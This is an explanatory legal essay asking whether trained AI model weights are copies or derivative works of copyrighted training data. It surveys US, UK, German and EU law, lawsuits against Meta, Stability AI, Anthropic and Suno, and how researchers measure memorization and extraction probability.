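# Are Trained Model Weights Derivative Works of Their Training Data?

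## What model weights are and which acts copyright controls

Model weights are the numbers, fixed at the end of training, that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model outputs. Developers produce them by running a training program over very large collections of text, images or music, much of it under copyright. A copyright owner controls copies of a work and works based on it, such as translations and film versions. Whether a file of weights counts as either is unsettled. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper (2026), counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge the training, and a growing number challenge the outputs. The weights themselves got little attention until November 2025, when a German court and an English court reached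 opposite conclusions about two different models.

The novelist Richard Kadrey might reasonably ask whether the weights of Meta's Llama language models are partly his, because his *Sandman Slim* was among the books used to train them. Meta took books in bulk from "shadow libraries", online collections where anyone can download copyrighted works for free, and had no licences from the authors, according to a case note by the law firm Goodwin, *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models Is Fair Use* (2025). Meta then published Llama weights online. In May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) reported more than six million downloads of one version of Llama 3 in a month.

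Kadrey and twelve other authors sued Meta, claiming, among other things, that the Llama models were themselves infringing derivative works, meaning works that recast, transform or adapt an earlier one. The judge dismissed that claim in 2023. No US court has yet decided the separate question of whether a model contains a copy of a book.

### How training produces the weights

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with a much smaller function that predicts a company's sales from its advertising budget. A first guess might be sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. A training program compares the predictions with real past sales, changes the two numbers a little to reduce the error, and repeats. It might end at 50 and 7,500. Those two numbers reflect the company's history, but no single sale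 appears in them. Llama 3.1 70B, a model that comes up often in this debate, has about 70 billion weights.

Since the function only accepts numbers, developers first convert text into tokens. A token is a number that stands for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (512 for the first GPT model, millions for some recent ones), so a novel may go through training in pieces.

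The weights start out random. The program then runs text through the network and has it predict each token from the tokens before it. The Copyright Office gives the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program checks which word comes next and shifts the weights slightly to make "people" more probable. It does the same for "in", "England", and the rest of the passage. Later it may reach a Lemony Snicket novel with the line "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and it then shifts the same weights slightly to make "sights" more probable.

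Training a language model looks for weights θ that maximize the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over all the training text, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token xₜ after the tokens before it. Image models learn from different data and often from a different task (many learn to remove random noise from pictures), but the result is also a file of adjusted numbers.

One novel is a tiny part of a model's training data. A language model that Google researchers described in 2022 was trained on more than two billion documents, including four million books. The finished model is also far smaller than its training data. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes, and its training images around 80,000. The set has roughly two billion images, so the model has about two bytes per image and cannot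 hold them all.

This is a good argument against the idea that a model is an archive of all its training data, but a much weaker one about any particular work, because training does not divide the model's capacity evenly among works. A text that appears many times in the data pulls the weights in the same direction many times. Inspecting the weights doesn't settle the matter either. A technician can point to the bits that encode chapter three in an ordinary text file, but Lemley and Cooper explain that this is generally impossible with weights. They add that companies are not hiding the answer, since developers typically don't know what a model has retained or where.

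### How a model turns weights into text

Weights need a separate procedure, called a decoding rule, to produce text. Given a prompt, the weights yield a probability for each possible next token, and the decoding rule picks one. The program adds that token to the prompt and repeats the process.

Some decoding rules pick the next token at random according to its probability, so after "Harry" the program might pick "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. Other rules are deterministic. The simplest, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time on the same hardware and settings. Neither kind of rule changes the weights.

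The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token compound quickly. If a model gives each of 50 successive tokens a probability of 0.9, random decoding will produce that exact passage about once in 200 tries. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 60 percent of the time. Greedy decoding would produce the passage every time in both cases, because it picks the most probable token, and any token with a probability above one half is the most probable. How easily a passage can be extracted from a model therefore depends partly on the weights and partly on the decoding method.

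Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude combine a model with software that can screen prompts and block certain outputs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights without that software. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that later fixes do not cure infringement during training, stresses that such filters leave the weights unchanged.

### Training copies, weights and outputs

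Disputes about AI and copyright often confuse three things that exist at different times: the copies a developer makes in order to train, the weights that training produces, and the text or images that users later get. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) lists eight stages between an author's work and a user's output, often handled by different companies, but the three-way split is enough to sort most of the legal claims.

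The novelist Andrea Bartz and other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which had copied and used four of Bartz's novels without permission, according to the court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The law firm Finnegan lists four kinds of copy that the order identifies for each book selected for training. Anthropic made the first three for training: a working copy for the training set, a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, and a tokenized copy, which it duplicated repeatedly during training. The fourth kind is the "compressed" copies that the authors alleged the finished models contain. The judge assumed this allegation was true without deciding whether it was. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, records that the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user infringing text.

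Evidence about one of these stages may prove very little about another. Proof that a company downloaded a pirated novel does not show that the weights contain it. The weights may also contain the novel even if the chatbot never quotes it, because a filter may block the quotations. In the United States, the usual defence of training is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. That defence can succeed for the training copies without settling the legal status of the weights file.

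### The rights involved and the limits of protection

The US Copyright Act gives authors several exclusive rights. The three that matter most here are the rights to reproduce a work in whole or in part, to adapt it into derivative works, and to distribute copies to the public. Authors also control public performance and display, which matter mainly for a model's outputs. To establish a basic case of infringement, an author must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. Courts then consider defences such as fair use.

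Most respondents to the Copyright Office's inquiry either agreed that the reproduction right applies to copying works for training or did not dispute it. The dispute is over whether fair use excuses that copying. Whether the right also applies to the weights is a harder question, because it isn't obvious that the file contains anything the author owns.

That depends on what copyright protects. It covers expression, meaning the particular words, images or notes an author chose, but not facts, ideas or general styles, which anyone may use. Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing creative work, gives an example in *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026). Copyright may stop you from selling your own version of *Star Wars*, but not from telling a story about people fighting in space. Creative Commons argues that AI models likewise pick out facts, ideas, general patterns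 and statistical relationships. If the weights contained only these, Kadrey would have no claim on them.

This argument depends on what "patterns" means. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a pattern in the training data can be a concept (cats have fur and four legs), a style (photorealism), or an entire training example, if the pattern is detailed enough. Nobody owns the way detective novels tend to open, but if a model gives overwhelming probability to each successive word of one particular detective novel, the pattern it has learned is the author's expression.

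*Sandman Slim* is one of the less dramatic cases in this range. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of the book and let it continue. The model wrote a first-person monologue in a similar hard-boiled voice. It named the hero, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt, but it did not follow Kadrey's text. Others are generally free to use a voice or a name. US law can protect a well-developed character, so the output may carry some legal risk, but it is far from a copy of the novel.

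### Three meanings of "derived from"

Much of the disagreement about whether weights are "derived from" a work comes from people using the phrase in different senses.

In a causal sense, weights derive from a work if they would have been different without it. This is true of practically every text in the training data. If Meta removed *Sandman Slim* and trained again from the same starting point, many of the 70 billion numbers would come out slightly different, but they would also change if Meta shuffled the books into another order. The causal sense also covers recipes, weather reports and novels long out of copyright. It may matter a good deal to people who think authors deserve a say, or a payment, whenever their work contributes to a product. But it is far too broad to determine who owns the file, because it would make almost everyone who has written on the internet a joint owner of every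 model.

In an informational sense, weights derive from a work if someone can recover the work, or a substantial part of it, from them. Machine learning researchers would call that memorization. Here two books from the same training data can come out very differently. Lemley and Cooper report that a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was enough to make Llama 3.1 70B generate nearly the whole book, using a deterministic decoding rule. The same procedure recovered no passage of *Sandman Slim*. Both novels helped to shape the weights, but only one of them demonstrably sits inside. (A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better method might still find something.)

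The legal sense concerns whether the weights meet the definition of a copy or a derivative work, which is a separate question from whether a work can be recovered from them. *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, might be perfectly recoverable from a model without infringing anything, because its copyright has expired. For works still under copyright, the U.S. Copyright Office links the two senses closely. In its view, copying the weights implicates the author's rights if and only if the model has retained substantial protectable expression from the work. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues disagree with linking them so closely, and argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that recovering training data from a model does not necessarily establish that a "copy" exists in it.

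### Why the file matters even if no output infringes

If a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, anyone who duplicates the weights file also duplicates the novel. US law generally treats that as infringement, absent a defence, even if the model never outputs the text and nobody reads the copy. The Copyright Office notes that people who had no part in the training could also be liable. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case brought by visual artists, a judge in 2024 allowed claims to proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished model.

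A developer might train a model in a country whose law allows it, then offer the model elsewhere. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reason in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that if the model contains copies, the developer would need a valid exception in each country where it makes the model available. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has asked for that in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

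The burden would fall more heavily on publishers of open-weight models, who invite the public to make millions of copies of the weights, than on companies that keep their weights on their own servers and make relatively few. Lemley and Cooper think this makes little sense as policy, since open distribution doesn't in itself make a model worse for authors, but they see it as the likely result of applying the law strictly.

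## Whether training on a work makes the weights a derivative work

In 2023, Kadrey and his co-plaintiffs lost their claim that training a model on a book is enough to make its weights a derivative work. This is the broadest claim a rights holder can make about a weights file, because it needs no evidence that anyone can recover a book from the model. If it is correct, every author whose work is in the training data has the same claim, whether or not the model memorized that work.

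### The definition and the argument from it

Section 106(2) of the US Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to prepare derivative works. Section 101, in govinfo's official text of *Title 17*, defines a derivative work as "a work based upon one or more preexisting works". The definition covers translations, musical arrangements, stage and film versions, art reproductions, abridgments, condensations and "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". It also covers revised and annotated editions if the result as a whole is an original work of authorship.

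Applied to a model, the argument for rights holders runs roughly as follows:

1. The weights depend on the work, because training on it changed them.
2. Anything that is based on an earlier work, and that recasts, transforms or adapts it, is a derivative work.
3. The weights recast the work's expression as numbers.
4. The weights are therefore a derivative work, and making them without permission infringes.

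Kadrey's complaint relied mostly on dependence, alleging that the Llama models "cannot function without the expressive information extracted" from the books. The National Music Publishers' Association emphasized the third premise more. It told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model becomes "an abstract agglomeration of its training material" that can generate verbatim copies, and that this fits the statutory definition squarely. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, answered that models "do not represent any protected aspects of the original works to users".

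The first premise is true, and the second stays close to the wording of the statute, but the third is doubtful. Some older ways of processing a book help show what would make the third premise true.

A French translation of *Sandman Slim* might share hardly a word with the original, but it is a derivative work because it keeps the plot, the characters, the order of the scenes and much of the imagery. So it is no defence that a novel is words and the weights are numbers. Losing material is no defence either, because when a novel is abridged from 100,000 words to 20,000, what remains is still the author's.

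A table of word frequencies might record that a novel uses "the" 5,000 times and "whiskey" 40 times. The table depends completely on the novel, far more than a language model's weights depend on any one book. But the counts are facts about the novel, and nobody could follow the story from them. If dependence were enough, the table would infringe, so the first premise isn't sufficient by itself.

A concordance lists the words in a book alphabetically with the places where they occur. Whether it is a derivative work could depend on how much detail it gives. A concordance with only page numbers is a reference tool, but if it gives the exact position of every word, including "the" and "and", a programmer could sort the entries by position and print the whole book.

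A language model is more like a table that records which words follow which. In a table of what follows each single word in "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times," "best" and "worst" each follow "the" once, so the table doesn't show which comes first. A table of what follows each run of three words has the same problem, because "it was the" occurs twice. With runs of four words, each run has only one continuation. All three tables contain only statistics about word order, but anyone who starts with "it was the best" can use the third to look up the remaining words one by one and recover the sentence exactly.

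Some of the patterns a neural network learns can be just as specific, although it doesn't store them in a table like this. The third premise can therefore be true of one book and false of another in the same file. The argument holds only if training on a work is always enough to make the premise true of that work.

A federal appeals court drew a similar line in 2015 in *Authors Guild v. Google*, a case about Google's scanning of millions of library books for its search engine. The court wrote that an author's right over derivative works ordinarily covers those that "re-present the protected aspects of the original work", and does not extend to supplying information about a book through a search tool. TechNet cites this decision, but it helps a developer less if the model's weights contain the text of a book, because Google also held full copies of the books and needed fair use to excuse them.

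### Substantial similarity

Almost every work is based on something earlier, so US courts have narrowed the definition of a derivative work. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), as reproduced by the Copyright Alliance, the judges explain that they developed criteria to bring the statute "to a manageable level". A derivative work must substantially incorporate protected material from the earlier work and exist in a concrete or permanent form.

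The rule about substantial incorporation goes back to *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a dispute over the film *E.T.* Lisa Litchfield claimed that the film infringed her musical play *Lokey from Maldemar*, and argued that a work can infringe the derivative work right without being substantially similar to the original. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected that argument. It held that a work based on an earlier one is derivative, in this sense, only if it takes enough protected expression to infringe. The Copyright Office cites decisions to the same effect from four other federal appeals courts.

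Courts in the Ninth Circuit test similarity in two steps. They compare specific expressive elements of the two works objectively, and then ask how similar the expression would seem to an ordinary reasonable observer without expert help. An ordinary observer would see no resemblance between a novel and the 70 billion numbers in a model, but that doesn't defeat the claim, because the same is true of a song and the bytes of an MP3 file. To compare the MP3 with the song, one plays it. The equivalent for a model is to run it, so the comparison depends on what the model can generate.

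Lemley and Cooper conclude that plaintiffs can't use the derivative work right to get around the limits on the right to make copies. (Lemley has represented defendants in the *Kadrey* and *Andersen* cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared.) A leading treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, calls the derivative work right "completely superfluous". Lemley and Cooper think that overstates things, because someone can make a derivative work by altering a physical copy without making a new one. In a 1988 case, for example, the Ninth Circuit found that a company had infringed by cutting pictures out of an art book and mounting them on tiles. Training a model is not much like that, so for weights the two rights largely coincide.

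### Concrete or permanent form

In *Lewis Galoob Toys Inc* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that a derivative work must also incorporate the protected work in a "concrete or permanent" form. Galoob sold the Game Genie, a device that players inserted between a game cartridge and a Nintendo console to change features of a game, such as a character's strength or speed. Nintendo argued that the altered displays were derivative works. According to vLex's text of the decision, Nintendo lost because the device did not alter the data in the cartridge and its effects were temporary.

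Weights are permanent enough. What a rights holder has trouble showing is that they incorporate the work.

*Micro Star* is more helpful to rights holders. FormGen published the game *Duke Nukem 3D* and encouraged players to build new levels and share them for free. Micro Star downloaded 300 of these levels and sold them on a disc called *Nuke It*. Each level was a map file, a set of instructions for where to put the game's pictures. According to Patent Arcade's *Micro Star v. Formgen*, Micro Star argued that the map files incorporated none of the game's artwork, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against it. According to SOFTIC (1999), a Japanese software institute, the judges reasoned that the map files described the game's displays as musical notation describes music. They also treated the new levels as sequels, which only the copyright owner may authorize.

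### The best reply for rights holders

Rights holders can draw three arguments from all this, and each gets them part of the way.

The statute expressly lists "condensation" as a form of derivative work, and there is a respectable technical argument that training condenses its data. Lemley and Cooper accept that language modelling is compression in a precise sense, because a model that predicts text well can, with a suitable coding scheme, encode text in fewer bits. But they add that this holds on average for the kind of text the model has learned, and does not mean that a particular training text can be recovered. Similarly, a critic who reads a thousand detective novels and writes two pages about the genre has condensed something, but not any individual novel. The statutory term therefore fits the weights only where they retain an individual work.

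Rights holders can also point out that the statute requires a copy to be fixed but does not expressly require this of a derivative work. The congressional report excerpted in Open Casebook's *Week 7* says that the reproduction and derivative-work rights overlap "to some extent", but its drafters thought that an unauthorized ballet or improvised performance could infringe even if nobody ever recorded it. Courts have nevertheless required something close to fixation. The law professor Tyler Ochoa, whom Lemley and Cooper quote, warned that without such a limit it would be illegal to imagine a modified version of a work.

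This could matter for a text that a model produces only once in a thousand attempts. There is a separate dispute in US law over whether such a text is stable enough in the weights to count as a copy. A plaintiff might hope to avoid that dispute by calling the weights a derivative work instead, but would still have to show substantial similarity.

*Micro Star* is the best precedent for the view that weights can be derivative works. Like a map file, weights contain no viewable picture or readable paragraph, but they can produce protected expression when suitable software runs them. The decision therefore makes it hard to argue that weights, being only numbers or instructions, can't infringe.

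*Micro Star v. FormGen* doesn't support the broader claim that all training produces derivative works. Every map on *Nuke It* put the player in Duke Nukem's world, with the game's own artwork. The judges noted that the result would be different if another game could use the same files to tell a different story, and a language model's weights can be used to tell almost any story. Lemley and Cooper add that the artwork was already fixed in the game, so the court did not need to find it in the map files. Llama does not come with separate copies of novels, so if the download contains any of their expression, it must be in the weights.

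The analogy is stronger for particular works. If a model draws the same cartoon character or continues the same novel almost whenever someone asks, its weights describe that expression much as the map files described the levels. But the claim then rests on what the model has retained, and the rights holder could equally argue that the weights contain a copy.

### Rulings on models

Two federal judges in the same California court dismissed the derivative work theory within three weeks of each other in 2023, for somewhat different reasons.

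In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI in the US District Court for the Northern District of California over Stable Diffusion, which the company had trained on images from the internet. They also sued Midjourney and DeviantArt, whose image generators allegedly relied on that model. Against DeviantArt, they claimed that the model contained compressed copies of the training images, that DeviantArt's product was a derivative work because it incorporated the model, and that every image the product generated was a derivative work too.

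The complaint was unclear about what a compressed copy was. It compared the model to a directory of billions of JPEG files, but it also described training as the application of mathematical methods. The defendants replied that nobody could compress five billion images into a working program. Judge William Orrick told the artists to define "compressed copies" and to plead facts in support. In a footnote, he wrote that the claim that the model was a derivative work failed "for the same reasons". He did not rule that a model could never be a derivative work. The artists' theory, as they had framed it, depended on the model containing their pictures, and they had not yet explained how it did.

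He dismissed the copyright claims against DeviantArt and Midjourney but let the artists amend them. The claim that Stability AI had copied Andersen's pictures for training went ahead.

The artists then rewrote their complaint. According to the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024), Orrick in August 2024 allowed the claims about compressed copies to proceed, along with a claim that Stability AI had induced others to infringe. The Copyright Office quotes his view that the claims could proceed at that stage even if the model held the works as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes plausible allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Orrick made no finding about what Stable Diffusion contains.

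In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023), Judge Vince Chhabria took one short paragraph to reject the theory that the Llama models were derivative works. He called it "nonsensical" and saw no way to understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books. The case continued over Meta's copying of the books for training, a claim Meta had not asked him to dismiss.

The law professor Eric Goldman welcomed the decision in a blog post, *Facebook's LLaMa Defeats Copyright Claims* (2023), and thought that derivative work arguments against language models should now fail. He wrote that, given how the models work, plaintiffs were highly unlikely to find outputs similar enough to their books. They would also need examples for each work, which would make class actions difficult. His prediction about outputs has held so far for *Sandman Slim*, but not for the first *Harry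 Potter* book.

The order makes more sense on a narrower reading. The complaint did not describe any output, let alone one that resembled a plaintiff's book, so Chhabria had only the fact of training to consider. Orrick distinguished *Kadrey* in 2024 because the artists had made materially different allegations about how Stable Diffusion was trained and how it works. The Copyright Office agrees with that distinction, since it too makes the derivative work claim depend on what the model has retained.

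### Rulings on outputs

Several plaintiffs extended the theory to the model's outputs, arguing that if the weights derive from every work in the training data, so does everything the model generates.

The plaintiffs in *Andersen* and *Kadrey* argued that they did not need to show any similarity between their works and the outputs, because the developers had copied the works in full during training. Both groups relied on *Range Road Music v. East Coast Foods*, a 2012 case about songs played in a bar. Someone the music companies had sent to the bar testified that the songs were theirs, and the owner offered no evidence to the contrary. The Ninth Circuit held that the companies did not also have to prove substantial similarity.

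Chhabria explained that the bar case did not help because the allegedly infringing performance there was of the plaintiffs' own songs. Kadrey and the others had shown that Meta copied their books at one stage, and wanted the court to assume that different text, generated later, also infringed. Orrick was also "not convinced" that such claims could survive without allegations of similarity. The artists had weakened their case by conceding that Stable Diffusion's images are generally unlikely to closely match any training image. Orrick also found it implausible that every training image was under copyright.

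Other judges have ruled the same way. Lemley and Cooper report that in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the California court dismissed the claim that every output of OpenAI's language models was an infringing derivative work. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026) describes a May 2026 ruling by Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York in the country musician Tony Justice's suit against Uncharted Labs, which makes the AI music generator Udio. Hellerstein dismissed the claim that Udio's outputs were unauthorized derivative works because the complaint lacked specific allegations, and he gave Justice 30 days to add some.

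Justice had more success in Massachusetts with a parallel suit against Suno, another music generator. Suno argued, much as other developers have, that music from its model is not invariably a derivative work of the recordings it was trained on (MLex, *Suno argues in US copyright case that AI-generated music isn't derivative work*, 2025). In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor let the claim proceed, although Justice and his co-plaintiffs had not identified any output that resembled their own songs.

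Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) sets out what persuaded Judge Saylor. The plaintiffs supplied about 100 outputs that copied or closely resembled other people's songs or imitated particular artists. They alleged that Suno had designed its model to mirror the songs it trained on, and they cited its chief executive's remarks that the model could replicate real artists' songs and vocals. Saylor thought it plausible to infer that the model had also produced something similar to the plaintiffs' songs. Suno objected that the plaintiffs could use its public tool to look for such outputs. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* quotes his reply that what the tool will produce for the plaintiffs now is a separate issue from what it has already produced for Suno.

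Saylor still expects the plaintiffs to prove similarity eventually. He and Hellerstein differed on how much a musician must allege before getting access to the developer's records, but neither accepted that an output infringes just because the model trained on a song.

Claims about specific outputs fare better. Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* describes a New York case in which authors alleged that ChatGPT could write highly accurate summaries of their books and outlines for sequels. OpenAI argued that they had not alleged substantial similarity, but in 2025 the court declined to dismiss the claim. Such a claim is closer to the statute's examples of derivative works, because a detailed enough summary of a novel may be an abridgment.

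The derivative work right may also apply more easily to the preparation of training data than to the weights. The Copyright Office notes that developers sometimes abridge, reorganize or rewrite works before training, for instance by having a language model rewrite human-written texts. A rewritten chapter can be an adaptation of the original whether or not the model later trained on it is one.

### Whether weights are a "work", and who would own them

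A developer might also object that a file of weights can't be a derivative work because it isn't a work at all. US copyright protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his machine as its sole author. Engineers choose a network's design, its training data and many settings, but a program calculates the weights, and no person picks any of the numbers for its expressive effect.

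This objection would also apply to a machine translation of *Sandman Slim*, which has no human translator, and it would be strange if a publisher could sell that translation without Kadrey's permission for that reason. The requirements for copyright protection can reasonably differ from the requirements for infringement. The Ninth Circuit drew that kind of distinction in *Galoob*, when it held that a derivative work must be fixed to be protected but not to infringe. How courts would apply the human authorship rule to a claim about weights is still open.

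Section 103(a) of the Copyright Act, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *17 U.S. Code § 101. Definitions*, extends copyright to derivative works but not to any part that uses earlier material unlawfully. If a court found that Llama's weights were an unauthorized derivative work of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, the section would deny copyright in the infringing parts but would not give Kadrey ownership of them. In 1989 a federal court in California applied the rule to a writer who had drafted a story for a fourth *Rocky* film without permission. He had no copyright in his version, so he could not sue when he believed that Sylvester Stallone had used it.

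Under the rule, Meta might lose any copyright it would otherwise have in the affected parts of Llama's weights, assuming that anyone could identify those parts. Kadrey could seek damages and an order against further copying, but the rule would not make him a part-owner of the model. If fair use excused Meta's use of his book, that use would be lawful and section 103(a) would take nothing away from Meta.

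### Adaptation in British, German and EU law

Section 21 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a closed list of adaptations, rather than an open-ended category of works "based upon" other works. For a novel or a play, the list covers translations, conversions between dramatic and non-dramatic form, and versions that tell the story mainly in pictures, such as comic strips. For music, it covers arrangements and transcriptions. Computer programs and databases have their own entries. Photographs, drawings, films and sound recordings have no adaptation right.

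An English court would therefore have rejected Andersen's theory that a model is an adaptation of her drawings. A novelist would have a slightly stronger case, but would have to argue that training "translates" a book into weights, which takes the word far beyond its usual meaning. Claimants in Britain have more reason to rely on the right against copying, which covers reproducing any substantial part of a work in any material form, including electronic storage.

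German law is broader because Section 23 of the Copyright Act covers adaptations and other transformations in general, without a closed list. For most works, anyone may make an adaptation privately and needs the author's consent only to publish or exploit it. Film versions and adaptations of database works are among the exceptions. A new work falls outside the section if it is sufficiently distant from the old one. Since 2021, the section has also exempted purely technical changes made to a work during text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections.

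A German novelist could argue that a company publishes a transformation of her book when it publishes its model's weights. She would have to show that the book's creative features are still recognizable in the weights. Showing that would also give her most of what she needs for a claim of reproduction.

EU law gives a rights holder another reason to plead reproduction rather than adaptation if she wants an argument that will work in several member states. The 2001 copyright directive harmonized the rights of reproduction, communication to the public and distribution, but not adaptation, which EU legislation covers only for software and databases. Each member state has its own adaptation rules for novels, pictures and songs. The harmonized reproduction right covers copying by any means and in any form, in whole or in part.

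GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, brought a case against Suno, and in July 2026 a Munich court prohibited four acts involving six musical compositions. Conventus Law lists these acts as copying for training, copying through memorization in the model, offering the model to the public, and copying and communicating the songs through the model's outputs, but does not list adaptation.

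## What memorization is and how it is measured

The derivative work claim in the US and part of the Munich ruling against Suno both depend on what a particular model has memorized. In machine learning, memorization is a technical term for a property of the model's weights that researchers can measure.

### The definition

Under a definition Cooper and Grimmelmann offer for lawyers, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

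The first part covers any method of reconstruction, including methods nobody has invented yet. Researchers usually prompt the model, but reading the text directly from the weights would also count.

The second part allows for small differences, such as a comma in place of a semicolon, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts a 50-token passage as near-verbatim if it is within five token edits of the original.

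The third part excludes short phrases that any fluent writer might produce. Experiments typically use passages of 50 tokens, or roughly 25 to 40 words. Copyright law sets no fixed length. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention a 1982 ruling that the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug infringed the film, although an earlier court had refused to protect the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

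As for the fourth part, a ChatGPT user asked for pictures of Darth Vader having a bike accident in Telford, England, and got recognizable images of the character. The model had combined what it learned about Darth Vader with what it learned about bike accidents. *Star Wars* contains no such accident, so the pictures were not near-copies of any training image. They may still infringe the copyright in the character, so a test for memorization can miss some of what a rights holder cares about.

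Extraction occurs when someone deliberately prompts a model for a piece of training data and gets it. Regurgitation occurs when a user gets training data without seeking it. Lemley and Cooper use the term this way, but Cooper and Grimmelmann also use it for deliberate extraction. Reconstruction is the recovery of training data by any method, with or without a prompt.

Memorization happens during training, while extraction and regurgitation happen when somebody uses the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with Google Books, which permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews but still has the complete scans in its database. OpenAI has answered *The New York Times* by calling the newspaper's prompts a misuse of ChatGPT. Misuse may affect who is responsible for the outputs, but the prompts came after training and can't have changed what was already in the weights.

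### Why a failed extraction proves little

A failed extraction shows only that one of many possible methods did not work. A 100-token prompt often recovers text that a 50-token prompt does not. Early studies usually made a single attempt with greedy decoding and counted only exact matches, so they missed passages that a model produces only some of the time or with a word changed.

OpenAI once claimed to have trained its ChatGPT models to avoid memorization. Researchers led by a Google DeepMind team then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to output training data instead. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the model had memorized this text all along. They compare the memorized text to the writing in papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. The writing was there even though the scrolls were too fragile to unroll, and scholars have only recently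 begun to read it using scans and machine learning.

Weights can also carry traces of a text that prompting does not reveal. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to identify which passages a model had been trained on from the probability it assigned to each one. In some experiments this worked very well even though they could not extract a single passage. Such a trace may fall far short of a near-exact copy.

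No known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized a work it trained on. A developer can rule out memorization by showing that neither the work nor a near-duplicate was in the training data.

### Extraction probability

Newer studies measure how likely a passage is to come out, instead of recording a yes or a no. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, take 100 tokens from a book, use the first 50 as a prompt, and calculate the chance that the model continues with exactly the next 50. This is the passage's extraction probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

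p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The researchers can find p without running the prompt thousands of times. They pass the real text through the model once and read off the probability it assigns to each actual next token. They then move 10 characters further into the book and repeat the calculation, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

The chance of getting the passage at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, a thousand attempts give a chance of about 63 percent, and it takes 2,995 attempts to reach 95 percent. For simplicity, the table assumes that every token in the passage has the same probability.

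| Probability of each token | Extraction probability of 50 tokens | Attempts for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.5 | 0.000000000000001 | about 3 million billion |

In their book study, Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.001. They chose this threshold as scientific evidence of memorization and note that copyright law may need a different one if a user would have to try thousands of times to extract a passage.

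The table's last column assumes the program picks tokens at random, so it can make a passage look harder to extract than it is. Greedy decoding would return any passage from the first four rows on the first attempt.

Greedy decoding departs from the book's text wherever the book's next token is not the most probable one. If that token has a probability of 0.3 and another has 0.6, greedy decoding picks the other. Beam search, another deterministic method, can recover the book's text because it keeps several partial continuations and compares their total probabilities. After the other token, the model has no memorized text to follow, so its best next tokens might have a probability of only 0.5 each. Two tokens later, that continuation has a total probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The book's continuation, at 0.99 per token, has 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.29, so beam search ranks it higher.

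The book study reports that when a passage has p around 0.001, deterministic methods can often recover a near-verbatim version of it in one try. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that one such search takes about as much computation as generating 20 ordinary samples. The one-in-a-thousand figure therefore applies to random sampling, and a determined user may need far less effort.

### Unseen text as a control for chance

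Models can also produce text they never trained on. Morris and colleagues therefore argue that generating a string does not prove a model memorized it, because a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before, and a clever enough prompt can make it output almost anything. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point when he joked about suing a toothpick company because a precise enough measurement of a toothpick, converted into English, would contain a *New York Times* article.

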